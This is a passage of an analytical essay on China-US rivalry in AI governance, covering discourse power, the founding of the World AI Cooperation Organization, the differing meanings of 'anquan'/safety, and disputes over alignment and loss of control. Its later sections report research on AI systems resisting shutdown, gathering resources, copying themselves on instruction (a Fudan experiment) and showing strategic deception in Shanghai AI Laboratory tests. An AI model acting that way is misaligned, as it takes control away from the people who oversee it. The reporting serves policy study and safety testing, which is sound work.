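In August, reporters asked the ministry about a reported American plan to tell countries in Washington's AI Opportunity Partnership, by letter, that they could not also belong to "duplicative" initiatives. Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) quotes the spokesperson Lin Jian's reply that all countries have the right to choose their partners. If the report was accurate, Washington was trying to keep its partners out of rival bodies as well as to lead its own.

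### What Lu Chuanying and Cai Cuihong cite

Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue wrote in *Pacific Journal* in late 2025 that the EU intends its AI Act to lock in control of the global agenda, and that safety testing has become Britain's means of gaining discourse power (*huayuquan*) in technology. Their article, *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, cites no speech by Vestager, von der Leyen or Sunak, though speeches by all three would have supported the argument.

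Lu and Cai Yue, both at Tongji University in Shanghai, cite the Action Plan to show that Washington wants small nuclear reactors to power its data centres, but they pass over its section on countering Chinese influence. They do not cite Obama or Biden's memorandum.

The American they rely on most is Vice President JD Vance, who told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". They report that line fairly. They also attribute to him a statement that algorithmic barriers are the last dam of the free world, which is hard to match with anything in the English transcript. His harshest remark there about China's kind of government is a warning against "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", which would have supported their argument nearly as well.

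Cai Cuihong, whose August 2026 interview described divisions among American firms, sets out a more developed theory in her 2025 article *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"). The article asks whether AI makes war between a rising power and an established one more likely. She argues that whoever sets the ethical norms and safety standards for AI holds discourse power over the technology worldwide, because they gain the right to define "safety", "controllability" and "transparency". She applies this to China as well as to the United States and the EU, arguing that all three shape how the world understands AI when they define what is safe.

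Her evidence of American intentions is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress. She cites the report four times and none of the five statements above. In one passage she quotes, the commissioners tell the US government to prepare to win the AI competition, but their recommendations did not bind the government. To her credit, she also quotes their warning that cutting all ties with China would damage American universities and companies.

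Other Chinese authors have cited Western leaders. The 2023 Shanghai report relied on Sunak's words, and Zhu and Su quoted Michael Kratsios on the OECD principles. But two articles by leading specialists contain almost no such quotations, which suggests that these specialists consider Western ambition too well established to need proof.

### Ambition, advantage and pretext

Chinese critics often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that Western governments want to write the rules, that the rules favour them, and that the concern about safety is a pretext.

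The Western ambition to write the rules is documented in the speakers' own words and in Biden's orders to his officials. The ambition is common, and Chinese writers have it for China too. Lu and Cai Yue conclude by urging China to build new "normative advantages" in AI governance, and Cai Cuihong wants China to move faster to gain discourse power over standards and ethics. Wanting to write the rules shouldn't disqualify anyone from proposing them, because that standard would exclude everyone.

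How far the rules favour their authors varies. The American export rule of January 2025 clearly favoured American companies, because it exempted companies based on where they were headquartered. Hassabis's plan would have mixed effects. American laboratories need the American market, so they would face the compulsory tests first, while a Chinese developer could keep selling in Jakarta or São Paulo. A slowdown that bound only American laboratories would help Chinese ones catch up, but one that bound everyone would preserve the American lead.

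The tests could help or hurt Chinese companies. Hassabis wants models to produce reasoning that people can read, and DeepSeek showed users its R1 model's full reasoning in January 2025, when OpenAI showed only a summary. A more serious problem for China is who runs the tests. Moonshot would have to hand an unreleased model to a body that works with American security agencies, and no American company would send its next model to a similar office in Shanghai. A company would give up little by submitting an open-weight model, because everyone gets the files a few weeks later, but submitting a closed one could expose trade secrets to a rival state.

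The claim of pretext does not follow from the other two. A government can want influence, gain from a rule and still believe that the danger is real. Von der Leyen quoted the 2023 warning about extinction in the same speech in which she asked for European leadership, and her ambition does not show that she doubted the warning. Evidence of a pretext might be a private admission, or a habit of enforcing safety rules against foreign companies while ignoring the same faults at home.

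Some evidence counts against the view that safety is a cover for dominance. Biden's memorandum told the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, and the most likely candidates were American. In June 2026 Washington's order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models from all users. Hassabis told Axios that the major laboratories' closed models, including Google's, would be dangerous too. Lu and Cai Yue mainly criticize the Trump administration for putting competitive advantage above safety. If they are right, Washington was hardly using safety as a cover in 2025, when it openly stated its wish to dominate AI.

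Cases are harder to judge when one act serves both safety and national advantage. Cai Cuihong, who blames neither side, writes that when one country adopts a restriction to guard against a risk, the other sees a bid for advantage and responds in kind. Her example is chip controls. She still treats loss of control of AI as a threat to all of humanity, and attributes the joint signature at Bletchley to fear of a disaster that would outweigh national interests.

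China's foreign ministry made a similar distinction in September 2026. Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower development of frontier AI, and Amodei had argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. On 14 September the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and confrontation served nobody, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day, reporters asked him how China judged the risks. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and pointed to a new edition of China's AI safety framework, released that Monday.

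## From the 2025 action plan to the World AI Cooperation Organization

Before 2025, China had signed other governments' AI texts and criticised the groups that wrote them, but it had no forum of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed one on 26 July 2025 at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) describes the planned organisation as part of China's effort to make AI development and governance more open and equitable worldwide.

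Hosting an organisation is a direct way to gain institutional discourse power. A secretariat prepares the papers that delegates discuss, and the host country usually supplies many of its staff. Chinese analysts made this point in 2023, when they accused Britain of wanting to house a global AI regulator in London.

### The action plan

On the day of Li Qiang's speech, China issued a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. It mostly listed work to be done, whereas the 2023 initiative had mostly set out principles. Governments were to build data centres and networks, improve the supply of data, limit AI's energy use and train people in poorer countries. They would write technical standards through existing bodies, namely ISO, IEC and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

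One point deals with *anquan* and calls for risk assessments, rules graded by risk, a testing system, shared information about threats, and research to make AI systems easier to interpret. British or American officials could have endorsed all of these measures. The plan also supports the UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI that governments agreed to create in 2024. It names no rival, although three days earlier the Trump administration had published its own action plan with a section on countering Chinese influence.

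Li Qiang was more critical in his speech. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and named the shortage of chips and limits on exchanges of skilled people as obstacles. He also complained that global AI governance was fragmented. That was an awkward argument for founding another organisation unless it absorbed or coordinated existing ones, and the UN already had a better claim to that role.

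China had already been gathering support among developing countries. In December 2024, five months after the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building, China and Zambia launched a "group of friends" on the subject at the UN, with more than 80 countries at its first meeting. Recruiting members for the organisation went more slowly. Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea, where he attended the leaders' session on 1 November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). But no country formally announced that it would join until the signing in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

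### The UN dialogue in Geneva

On 6 and 7 July, ten days before the signing, the UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The most detailed account is *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and meeting summary from Brookings. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups. Representatives of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. The sessions covered the opportunities AI offers, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights and oversight.

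Before the meeting, organisers spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This is some of the best available evidence on whether support for China's preferred agenda extends beyond China, because governments with very different relations to Beijing, as a group, chose training and access over safety. The ranking does not show how strongly they preferred it, and a government that wants foreign aid has an obvious reason to put capacity-building first. Even so, the ranking makes it hard to argue that Beijing invented the demand for capacity-building.

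A panel of 40 scientists, led by Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. It estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The panel found that countries are divided by their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as by their access to it, which is close to what Chinese officials mean when they demand a voice for developing countries. China, however, is on the richer side of this divide, and the other 191 countries share the remaining tenth. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

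Washington sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and growth. In a discussion at Brookings, several people thought the meeting gave developing countries their first real chance to influence global AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The weakness of the dialogue may help explain why China wanted a separate body after years of calling the UN its preferred venue. A dialogue among 193 governments that meets twice can't write a technical standard or run a training programme. China also has far more control over the agenda of a body it proposed and hosts than over that of a UN meeting.

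### Twenty-nine founders

In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, governments signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Press accounts differ over whether the 29 signatories include China. The Indian Express wrote that 29 countries signed "along with China", which would make 30. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and then that representatives of 29 countries signed, which can be read either way.

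China is one of the 29 founding members. ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency, printed a full list of the 29 that includes China. Reuters counted 10 African and 12 Asian founders, and ANTARA's list has 12 Asian countries only if China is counted. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) also counts China among the 29.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

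| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
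| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

No member of the G7 or the EU had signed. Neither had India, which had hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi earlier in the year and also presents itself as a voice for developing countries. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies, had not signed, and neither had Nigeria or Singapore. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but his country did not sign.

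Participants in the Brookings discussion were right that WAICO had no Western members, but wrong that it had "few African participants". A week before the discussion, more than a third of its founders were African.

WAICO's 29 founders differ sharply from the participants in earlier Western-led meetings. Only four of them, Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and most of the others had never been asked to. WAICO therefore gathered many governments that nobody had consulted about frontier AI, but it did not bring them together with the governments that had written the Bletchley text.

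Some members also joined American initiatives. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. He had also signed the joint statement on the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. In June, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led project to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. In August, the United States was reported to be planning to bar partners from "duplicative" initiatives, which would have put Kazakhstan in a difficult position.

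Indonesia's coordinating minister for the economy, Airlangga Hartarto, said that joining WAICO did not mean taking sides. In JawaPos' *Indonesia Jadi Pendiri Organisasi AI Dunia*, he says that Indonesia is also taking part in Pax Silica and that the two have somewhat different priorities. He has a point, because Pax Silica is about securing factories and minerals, while WAICO is mainly about training and rules. A medium-sized country gains from being in both as long as neither sponsor makes it choose.

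### What the founders agreed to

According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way. The ministry says WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy.

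Following the UN Charter does not make WAICO part of the UN. ANTARA says it was established "under the United Nations framework", but the ministry's summary calls it independent, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, says it is outside the UN system. Secretary-General António Guterres's attendance at the ceremony gave WAICO some prestige but did not make it a UN body. An organisation becomes a UN specialised agency only through a formal agreement with the UN.

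Members' accounts give more detail about WAICO's work. Interfax, relaying Belarus's state news agency, lists training, support for open-source AI, common approaches to technical standards and governance rules, and a platform to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an organisation of mostly post-Soviet communications ministries, lists "harmonizing technical standards" first among WAICO's main functions. Indonesia's government described the scope as civilian AI, according to MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026). The scope therefore excludes military AI, as both UN resolutions of 2024 did.

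WAICO could influence non-members most through standards. If its members agreed on a common text, they could take it to ISO, where each country has one vote in a committee it has joined as a full member. A draft ISO standard needs two-thirds of those members' votes and fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. WAICO members voting together could therefore help a Chinese draft pass or block an American one. But they would first have to join the committee and send engineers who could follow its work, and many founding members lack such engineers. China's training would help with that, and the trainees would probably learn from Chinese standards.

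The ministry's summary does not cover how members vote, who pays or how they choose the organisation's head. China's power in the organisation will largely depend on these rules. If votes are equal, China would have one of 37, although it would still draft many of the papers. A consensus rule would let any member, large or small, block a decision. Votes weighted by contributions would favour China heavily. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing in 2016, it has slightly more than a quarter of the votes, and the most important decisions need three-quarters, so China can veto them.

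After signing a treaty, most governments must ratify it at home before it binds them. The Indian Express reported prematurely that WAICO had been "made operational". Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026) reports that China's planning agency and foreign ministry met the signatories on 17 July to discuss how to build and run the organization. A headline on the same page, dated two days later, says that China will work with the founders to start operations as soon as possible.

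### Xi's speech of 17 July

Xi opened the conference the day after the signing. The fullest English account is by Li (2026), in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Xi set out four principles:

1. Countries should be open and let innovation drive development.
2. They should be more aware of risk and keep AI "secure and controllable".
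3. They should be inclusive, and civilisations should learn from one another.
4. They should show solidarity and improve global governance.

The second principle overlaps most with Western safety policy. The third, on culture and values, is easier to understand in light of the older Chinese argument about human rights, that one civilisation should not be judged by another's standards.

Xi named no country, but he asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". China often uses the first phrase to object to American export controls, especially on chips. Xi also said AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo performance by one country.

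The charge of overstretching needs a test, and a reasonable one is whether a restriction goes much further than the danger requires. Chip controls are hard to judge this way because the same chips can train a weather model or a system for planning missile strikes, and an exporter cannot easily tell which a buyer will do.

Washington's June directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a clearer case. The worry was that users could jailbreak Fable 5, but the government restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could still have misused the models while a British hospital would have been barred from using them properly. On the public evidence, that went further than the danger required. However, the directive is weak evidence of containment, because Anthropic already did not offer its models in mainland China and the people who lost access were mostly in countries friendly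 to the United States.

This is probably why the complaint reached beyond China's usual supporters. The Indian Express gives the directive as an example of how legitimate safety worries can become a "cloak" for denying technology to other countries. It thinks environmental and child labour standards have been used this way in trade, but it also calls the risk of AI misuse very high. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica want assurances that they will keep access to American frontier models. These governments had joined the American project only weeks before, and they were worried about depending on American decisions.

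The test also applies to China, which has required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, since August 2023 on national security grounds. It later did the same with several rare earths. Chinese regulators also keep many foreign websites and AI services from the public, partly in the name of *anquan*. Some of these measures may pass the test, but China can't consistently object to other countries stretching the concept without examining its own use of it.

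### What China offered

The speech also contained promises that outsiders can check. China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. It will open AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and will give 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese AI weather warning system.

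Five thousand places is a modest number. It comes to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight per country if China divided them equally among some 130 developing countries. That could still matter in a ministry with no AI specialists. Lesotho could staff a small office with the people trained over two or three years, though a short seminar does not produce an engineer who can test a model. The weather system could do more immediate good, because a flood warning is useful to people who never use a computer.

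China's planning agency added an action plan covering eight areas and a collection of successful AI projects in more than 20 countries. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion total downloads of Chinese open models. Download figures count files, and one engineer can download the same model many times, but developers in poor countries do get a free model they can adapt without asking permission.

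### A bid for control or a remedy

Tanner and colleagues describe WAICO as part of China's ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". The participants they report on were more dismissive and saw the launch as mostly optics, without clear commitments. The Indian Express, which is fairly sympathetic, still expects WAICO to carry "the stamp of China", since no other member has comparable AI companies. People who suspect that China is trying to control norms can point to the headquarters, the Chinese proposal and the planned work on standards.

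Those are good reasons to expect Chinese influence. But they are weaker evidence of motive, because WAICO's critics, like Chinese critics of Britain's plans for London, infer the purpose from who would gain. WAICO's critics could also keep their suspicion after almost any outcome, seeing it as optics if few countries join and as a bloc if many do.

What WAICO does matters more than China's intentions, and its members could judge its conduct fairly soon. They could see whether they can change a Chinese draft or elect a head whom Beijing did not choose. They might also propose a rule that would burden Chinese developers. For example, Kenya or Brazil could want Moonshot and DeepSeek to publish tests for dangerous abilities before releasing open models, since any danger from those models would reach their countries as easily as China. If members can get a rule like that adopted, and China obeys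 it, WAICO will be more than an instrument of its host.

Supporters argue that existing AI governance leaves many countries unrepresented, and the evidence supports this. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none. China had signed the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration, so it was not among the 118.

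Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He called WAICO a natural development of Xi's 2023 initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading international institution. Neither was likely to criticise the host at his own ceremony, so Guterres's attendance matters more than the praise.

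Ministers and news outlets in the member countries explained their interest in terms close to the Chinese idea of discourse power. Belarus's communications minister spoke of helping to form the international agenda. ANTARA wrote that countries present from the start of norm-making are better placed to have their interests reflected. Airlangga said that Indonesia wanted to help decide the direction of AI instead of only using it. These governments want institutional discourse power for themselves and saw Shanghai as a place to gain it.

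The report by KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, is a small example of how influence can also run the other way. It has passages about Xi's speech and China's AI industry that match Xinhua's report nearly word for word. News organisations everywhere reprint agency copy because it is cheap, so this needn't reflect any instruction from Beijing. Still, Kenya had just joined the organisation, and KBC's readers learned about it largely in China's words.

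Giving governments seats also helps the people they govern less than supporters suggest. WAICO gives Myanmar's military rulers and the government of Belarus a voice, but that will not necessarily help citizens whom those governments watch with AI. In the Geneva consultations, groups other than governments mostly put safety before capacity-building. An intergovernmental organisation that follows its members' preferences would probably reverse that order, and nothing in China's summary of the agreement gives campaigners or independent scientists a seat.

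A seat in Shanghai also doesn't give Zambia or Pakistan a say over the models most people regard as the most capable. Most of these are made by American companies, which are subject to American law and, in Europe, to the AI Act. WAICO could influence these companies only indirectly, for example if enough members required a common test before buying any model. That would work only if the members' markets were large enough to matter to the companies, and only China's is very large, with Brazil's and Indonesia's some way behind.

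### Since the signing

WAICO's visible activity after July was mostly recruitment. Vietnam and Iran signed in late July. Vietnam's government has close ties with both Washington and Beijing, while Iran's presence will make it harder for American allies to join. China has also pursued its aims outside WAICO. At the ITU's July summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for testing large models. This would give the academy a chance to help design tests, a chance China lacks in the network of AI safety institutes that met in San Francisco.

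In November, shortly before Trump was due in Shenzhen for the APEC summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. According to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which cites the South China Morning Post, he wrote in the *People's Daily* that the two countries could compete and still cooperate. The United States was very unlikely to accept, so China had little to lose by making the offer. A refusal would support China's claim that WAICO is open and that Washington prefers closed groups. If the United States had accepted, China would have had to share control of the agenda with a stronger AI power.

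## Disputed words: safety, alignment, loss of control and superintelligence

WAICO's members plan to work on common standards, which require everyone to read their terms in the same way. This is difficult for the word "safety" in Chinese and English, and disputes have since arisen over "alignment", "loss of control" and, most recently, "superintelligence".

### *Anquan* in the safety framework

In September 2024 the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, which Wang Xiujun had addressed in 2016, published the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架). The framework is non-binding guidance meant to put Xi's 2023 initiative into practice. It sorts AI risks into those that come from the technology itself and those that come from its use.

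The first group includes the risks an English-speaking engineer would expect, such as unreliable answers, bias, poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. It also includes the risk that certain countries will use export restrictions and technological barriers to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. In the second group, under "cognitive" risks, the committee warns that social-media bots could seize *huayuquan* and agenda-setting power online and so sway the public's values. A chatbot that invents facts, American export controls and a hostile propaganda campaign all count as risks to *anquan*, so one document can treat them as a single subject.

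The committee also issued an English version, which translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title and most of the headings, but as "security" for supply chains and computing infrastructure. Chinese uses the same word for both, so the translators had to choose, and an English reader may wonder why a document on AI safety deals with trade restrictions.

Translation from English into Chinese also loses meaning. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted the institute to concentrate on crime and national security, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Both names are usually translated the same way in Chinese, so a reader in Beijing could easily miss a policy change that the British government wanted everyone to notice. The renaming also shows that English speakers argue over the boundary between safety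 and security, even though English has separate words for them.

In practice, Chinese regulators have mostly tested chatbots for content. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In early 2024 the same standards committee published technical requirements that set numerical tests for this. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first group of which concerns political content such as subversion of state power and separatism. The model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may decline no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer, so that it can't pass by refusing everything.

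A Chinese company can truthfully say that its chatbot has passed an *anquan* assessment, which an English translation will probably call a safety assessment. Even if nobody intends to mislead, a foreign official may then assume that somebody checked whether the model could help write malware or design a pathogen, when the test is mainly about what the model says.

The committee published version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. The new version added a third group, "derivative" risks, which arise when a society uses AI widely. These include lost jobs, heavy demand for energy and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. The committee also proposed five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where a system is used, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. A third edition followed in September 2026.

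The Chinese supply-chain item serves Chinese interests, just as Chinese critics say Western definitions serve Western ones. It makes a government that cuts off chips a source of AI risk. But the same questions apply to it as to a Western definition. Chip shortages can leave a hospital or a power company dependent on old hardware, and American agencies also worry about supply chains. Applied consistently, the definition would also make China a source of risk, since its export licensing for gallium and rare earths can interrupt the supply of electronics.

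### Whose values?

"Value alignment" means making an AI system act on the intentions and values that people want it to have. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, popularised the term in the mid-2010s. The philosopher Iason Gabriel later distinguished the technical problem of reliably getting any values into a system from the normative problem of choosing which values to put in. Chinese writers adopted the term as 价值对齐 (*jiazhi duiqi*) and have pressed hard on the normative question of whose values AI should be aligned with.

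Their suspicion resembles the older argument about human rights. "Alignment" sounds like a purely technical matter. If the leading companies align their models with American or European values and sell them everywhere, those values spread as a technical feature that no foreign government agreed to. Cai Cuihong argues more generally that whoever sets ethical norms for AI gains the right to define its key terms, and this argument applies to alignment.

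Values could enter at several points in the usual method of alignment. A company trains a model on a very large amount of text, much of it English. People then compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The company trains a second model to predict those preferences and adjusts the first model until its answers score well. Some companies replace part of the human judging with a written list of principles that a model uses to criticise its own answers. People choose the text, instruct the judges and write the principles.

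In 2023 Anthropic researchers put questions from international opinion surveys to one of the company's own models and compared its answers with those of people in each country. By default the answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked how someone in China or Russia would answer, the model's answers moved closer to opinion there, though they sometimes relied on crude stereotypes. Asking in another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of that language's speakers. The study covered one company's model and a set of survey questions, but it supports the main point of the Chinese complaint.

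"Western" is still too simple a label for what goes into aligning a model. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Among those who answered a survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. The contractors followed OpenAI's written instructions, which probably mattered more than their nationality. Anthropic's first published list of principles drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Zhang Pengchun, a Chinese diplomat and philosopher, was vice-chair of the UN commission that drafted the declaration, and China, then under the Nationalist government, voted for it in 1948, though Chinese critics might well count it as a Western text.

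The Chinese framework accepts alignment as a useful and neutral technique and takes the values from Chinese law. In the 2024 version, the committee tells developers to design effective and reliable alignment algorithms so that risks to values and ethics stay under control. The official list of twelve core socialist values includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, and a Western company could adopt most of it word for word. The lists of forbidden answers have far more influence on how a model behaves.

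Beijing wants AI models to be aligned with the state's values, at least when they are offered to the Chinese public. This is consistent with its belief that each country should judge by its own standards. This position is less helpful to Chinese users whose values differ from the government's, because they have no more say over these models than users in Jakarta have over American ones.

The question of whose values a model follows is less pressing for open-weight models than for closed ones. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity took DeepSeek's R1 model, retrained it on questions that Chinese rules discourage, and released a version that discussed the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A Chinese company can likewise retrain an American open model to follow Chinese rules. Anyone with the weights, some engineers and a modest budget can replace the developer's values, while customers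 of a closed model have to accept what the seller offers.

Much of alignment also has little to do with culture. Russell and others worry about a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. A bank in Shanghai and a bank in Chicago both want a software agent that reports failed transactions honestly and stays off servers it has no permission to enter. Chinese researchers have worked on this kind of alignment as well. In a 2022 experiment in *Science Robotics*, a team led by Zhu Songchun (朱松纯), who heads an AI institute in Beijing, had people play a game with a squad of robot scouts. The robots had to work out from a player's feedback how much that player cared about speed, safety or gathering resources, and they explained their choices so that the player could understand them too. The method inferred an individual player's priorities within the game and did not rely on specifically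 Chinese or American values.

It therefore makes sense to ask "Whose values?" about how a chatbot discusses Taiwan, abortion or religion. But the question is a poor reason to dismiss research on systems that deceive their users, because no government wants to be deceived by its own software.

### Loss of control

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. Later researchers made this worry more precise by arguing that a system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more money and computing power. A capable system with a badly chosen goal might therefore resist being shut down, copy itself or gather resources without being hostile to anyone. Most of these researchers worked in the United States and Britain.

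Chinese officials have mostly treated loss of control as a real risk. This may surprise readers of Chinese writing on discourse power, who might expect officials to call it a Western story that justifies Western control. In his July 2023 speech to the Security Council, more than three months before the Bletchley summit, Ambassador Zhang Jun complained of "exclusive small clubs" but also asked governments to make sure that no risk beyond human control occurred and that people could press a stop button at a critical moment.

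The 2024 framework was much more explicit. The last item in its list of risks from the use of AI was that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from human beings. In version 2.0, the committee added preventing loss of control to the framework's governing principles and described loss of control as a threat to human survival and development. It also suggested emergency "circuit breakers" for extreme cases.

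Xi Jinping has since said much the same to Donald Trump. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the APEC summit, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", in the wording of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This was plainer than "secure and controllable", which he had used in Shanghai in July.

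These statements are the best evidence that Chinese authorities can accept a warning while rejecting its author's standing, as Zhang Jun did in a single speech. Officials could easily have rejected the warning, since American companies and researchers had done most to spread it and Ng and LeCun had already given reasons to distrust it. Accepting it also gave them little advantage. China could have used the warning to press the American companies ahead of it to slow down, but when the heads of those companies proposed doing so in September 2026, the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering instead of taking up the offer.

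A sceptic can reply that adopting a term is also a way to redefine it, and the Chinese texts give this some support. One difference is self-awareness, which Western safety researchers usually leave out of the definition. A system can work around its operators without being conscious, just as a chess program can trap a queen without wanting to, so self-awareness is the wrong sign for a regulator to wait for.

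The Chinese words for control also have a wider range of meaning. *Shikong* (失控), the usual term for loss of control, also appears in version 2.0 for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In that case people are out of control, and the machine is doing what they ask. *Kekong* (可控), "controllable", has long been used in Chinese technology policy in the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which describes technology that China can build and maintain without depending on foreigners. When an official promises AI that is "safe and controllable", the controller could be human beings in general, the operator, or the state. Xi's wording in Shenzhen avoided this ambiguity by naming humans.

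Chinese researchers' tests make it easier to judge how far the meaning of "loss of control" has changed. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported connecting two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let them run commands on a computer. The team told each model to make a working copy of itself without human help. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten attempts and Alibaba's in nine. The experiment shows that the Fudan team understood loss of control much as British and American testers did. It does not show that the models would copy themselves unprompted or escape from a guarded server, because they were following an instruction on a machine that already held their files.

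The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in 2025. With Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, it published a framework for managing the most severe risks, then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against it. The tests covered self-replication, strategic deception and AI that improves itself without supervision, as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of the models crossed a "red line", though some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication and deception. Nearly all of these risk categories would be familiar to developers in London or San Francisco.

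On this evidence, the Chinese meaning has the same core but covers more. Enforcement is weaker, since the national standard for generative AI that China adopted in 2025 is still mainly about content and the two safety frameworks are not binding. Loss of control is an established concern in Chinese official language and a growing one in Chinese laboratories, but Chinese companies have faced far more regulatory risk from a chatbot's remarks about Xi than from its ability to copy itself. American federal law did not require tests for loss of control either.

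### Trump's "super intelligence"

Before September 2026 "superintelligence" had a fairly settled meaning and referred to something that did not yet exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every field. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement along with Hinton and Bengio. The Chinese term, 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*), is a literal translation and had the same meaning.

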